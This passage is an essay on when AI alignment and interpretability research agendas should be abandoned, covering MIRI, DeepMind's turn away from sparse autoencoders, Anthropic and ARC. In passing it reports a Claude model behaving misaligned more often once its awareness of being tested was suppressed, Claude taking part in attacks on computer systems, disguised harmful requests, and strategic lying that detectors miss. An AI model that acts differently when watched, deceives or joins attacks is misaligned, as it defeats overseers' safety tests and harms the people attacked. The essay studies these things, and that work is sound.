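MIRI later moved to policy for a different kind of reason. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said that some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The public had also responded better than expected to warnings about extinction, including an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for an international agreement to halt the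 most advanced AI development. So researchers can have good reason to leave a theory even without new evidence against it, because another approach has become more promising. One staff member disagreed in the update, arguing that research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term.

Google DeepMind's first decision is the easiest to check. Its team had worked on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list, and hoped that each item would match one concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve the autoencoders' scores for reproducing the model's activity, although nobody knew what score would make them useful.

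The team then tested the autoencoder on a real task, detecting harmful requests, including some disguised by tricks that had not appeared in training. It had expected a detector based on a few clear concepts to cope better with new tricks, but *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reports the opposite. A linear probe, which adds up the model's internal values using learned weights, was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. Detectors that used about 20 of the autoencoder's items did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

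Smith and colleagues did not think this was enough by itself to change direction, but other groups had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. That result was not fully independent, because two of the paper's five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were on the DeepMind team. The reasoning is still good, because if autoencoders were a big step forward, several groups looking for cases where they beat simpler methods should have found more of them. The team said it would return to autoencoders if there were a promising idea for an important problem or significant progress on the method's main flaws.

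By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had also given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It answered the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?", but kept its aim of making AGI go well. The team used a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one example of what researchers can do with only a very partial understanding of a model. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour because the model recognised that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single steering vector to make the model less aware of this, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

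Anthropic had pursued a similar goal for longer. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes Anthropic's original 2021 aim of working out a model's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable code. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that a complete account of those computations had proved difficult, but most of his reasons for changing priorities concerned new and urgent work. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look inside them. Claude had also taken part in attacks on real computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

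These groups may have stopped too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons in an image network that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata mostly blames ordinary design flaws in that network. He reports that fixing them, without changing the network's size or training data, makes 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He calls this a working hypothesis, and interpreting neurons is not the same as understanding a whole language model. But researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely to separate the concepts they believed were packed together. If Cammarata is right,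 the failure of sparse autoencoders is weak evidence about whether people can understand networks.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a page on a Stanford website, makes another argument for patience. It says that researchers who improve models after their main training also faced reports that their breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but carried on and made progress. They were able to carry on because they can score each new model and soon find out whether their work is succeeding. Someone working on a theory of abstraction may not find out for years.

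### What each judge knows

In all of these cases, the people doing the work made the decision. Others with different knowledge and different things to lose could also have judged the work.

| Judge | What they know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents | Almost everything, including unpublished failures | Their jobs, their reputations and years of work |
| Former members | The inside story until they left | Friendships, and their reason for leaving if the work succeeds |
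| Outside reviewers | Published work and the wider field | Usually little, but perhaps future funding |
| Funders | Private proposals and rival projects | Money and a reputation for choosing well |
| Open competitions | How well each method does on one task | Nothing, though the organisers may |

Proponents can be honest and still fool themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare SAEs with. It also matters what happens to proponents after they stop. DeepMind's and Anthropic's researchers could keep studying the same models for the same employers, but an organisation built around one theory may have to close. Timaeus's leaders are in a better position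 now that they have helped to found Resolution, which could drop SLT and continue with its other approaches.

Former members can be unusually frank, as Matolcsi was about ARC. But people often leave because they have lost confidence, so former members tend to be more pessimistic than those who stay. They may also leave for personal reasons, as Alex Turner partly did when he burned out on theory. Their knowledge soon becomes outdated.

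Outside reviewers sometimes see a problem early. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) pointed out that inserting one autoencoder into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but he still guessed that autoencoders could be useful. Bushnaq had found a real weakness before the DeepMind team changed course, but only the team's practical tests showed how much such weaknesses mattered.

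Quick reviews are less useful for deciding whether to stop. Arb Research says its reviewers specialize in almost none of the areas they cover. Coefficient Giving paid for both the survey and some of the research the survey covers. It gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and is now a major funder of Resolution. Nothing suggests that this affected the survey.

Funders can compare projects and have the power to end them. In 2020, the year MIRI called its main project largely a failure, donors gave it about $6.4 million. That was reasonable if they were backing the people rather than the theory, but they could see very little of what their money had funded. When MIRI raised funds in 2025, one reader asked for the costs and working hours of its undisclosed projects. An employee replied that the lack of complete public lists of MIRI's outputs and spending was not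 due to fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Funders could require a private account of failed projects before making the next grant.

In an open competition, nobody's hopes affect the score. In the first round of ARC's contest, variations on sampling did better than ARC had expected. But a competition needs a task that can be scored, and nobody has yet devised one for deciding whether a concept is natural. The organisers can also make the task easier for their favourite method. It would be sensible for proponents to write the test, since they know best what their theory implies. Someone with no stake in the result would run it, and a funder would decide in advance what follows from the result.

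### A workable stopping rule

Anthropic already publishes some of its safety goals in a suitable form, so readers can see what it promised, by when and how sure it was. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding ways round Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence. It met the goal in October and kept it in a public archive. This was an engineering goal, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

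A theoretical agenda also needs a limit on how often its deadline can be extended. DeepMind's team aims for signs of progress within two weeks. If researchers want more time, the team advises them to set a new deadline, but only once. Theories need months or years, but the same approach partly answers Feyerabend's objection. The deadline is still somewhat arbitrary, but researchers who have fixed it in advance can't keep moving it after they see the results.

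For example, ARC could promise to match sampling on its trained network with 432 parameters by the end of August 2027, the end of Christiano's window for finding out whether ARC is going to fail. Outsiders would run the test. If ARC failed, it could have one six-month extension, but only if it had at least halved the gap between its error and sampling's. If it failed again, most of its researchers would move to other work, and two or three would stay in case the theory was sound after all. ARC would also say in advance what would bring the others back, such as someone else solving the problem. ARC has made no such promise.

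Wentworth would find it harder to write a rule like this, because he is still looking for the next piece of his theory. He could instead name a date by which researchers outside his project should be using natural latents to solve a problem of their own. That test would take longer and its result would be easier to dispute, and other researchers might ignore a good idea for reasons unrelated to its quality.

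Any such rule will end some sound theories that are merely slow. Under the made-up numbers above, a three-year limit would end a third of them. It will also spare some unsound theories, because researchers who know the test may learn to pass it without solving the real problem. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically.

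The worst mistake would be for everyone to stop at once. If every funder and laboratory used the same limit and interpreted the same disappointing results the same way, nobody would be left to discover the misreading. Funders can reduce this risk by choosing different limits and by paying a few people to keep working on each abandoned idea. The early evidence about tangled neurons had convinced Cammarata too, and he changed his mind only after many months of studying neurons again.
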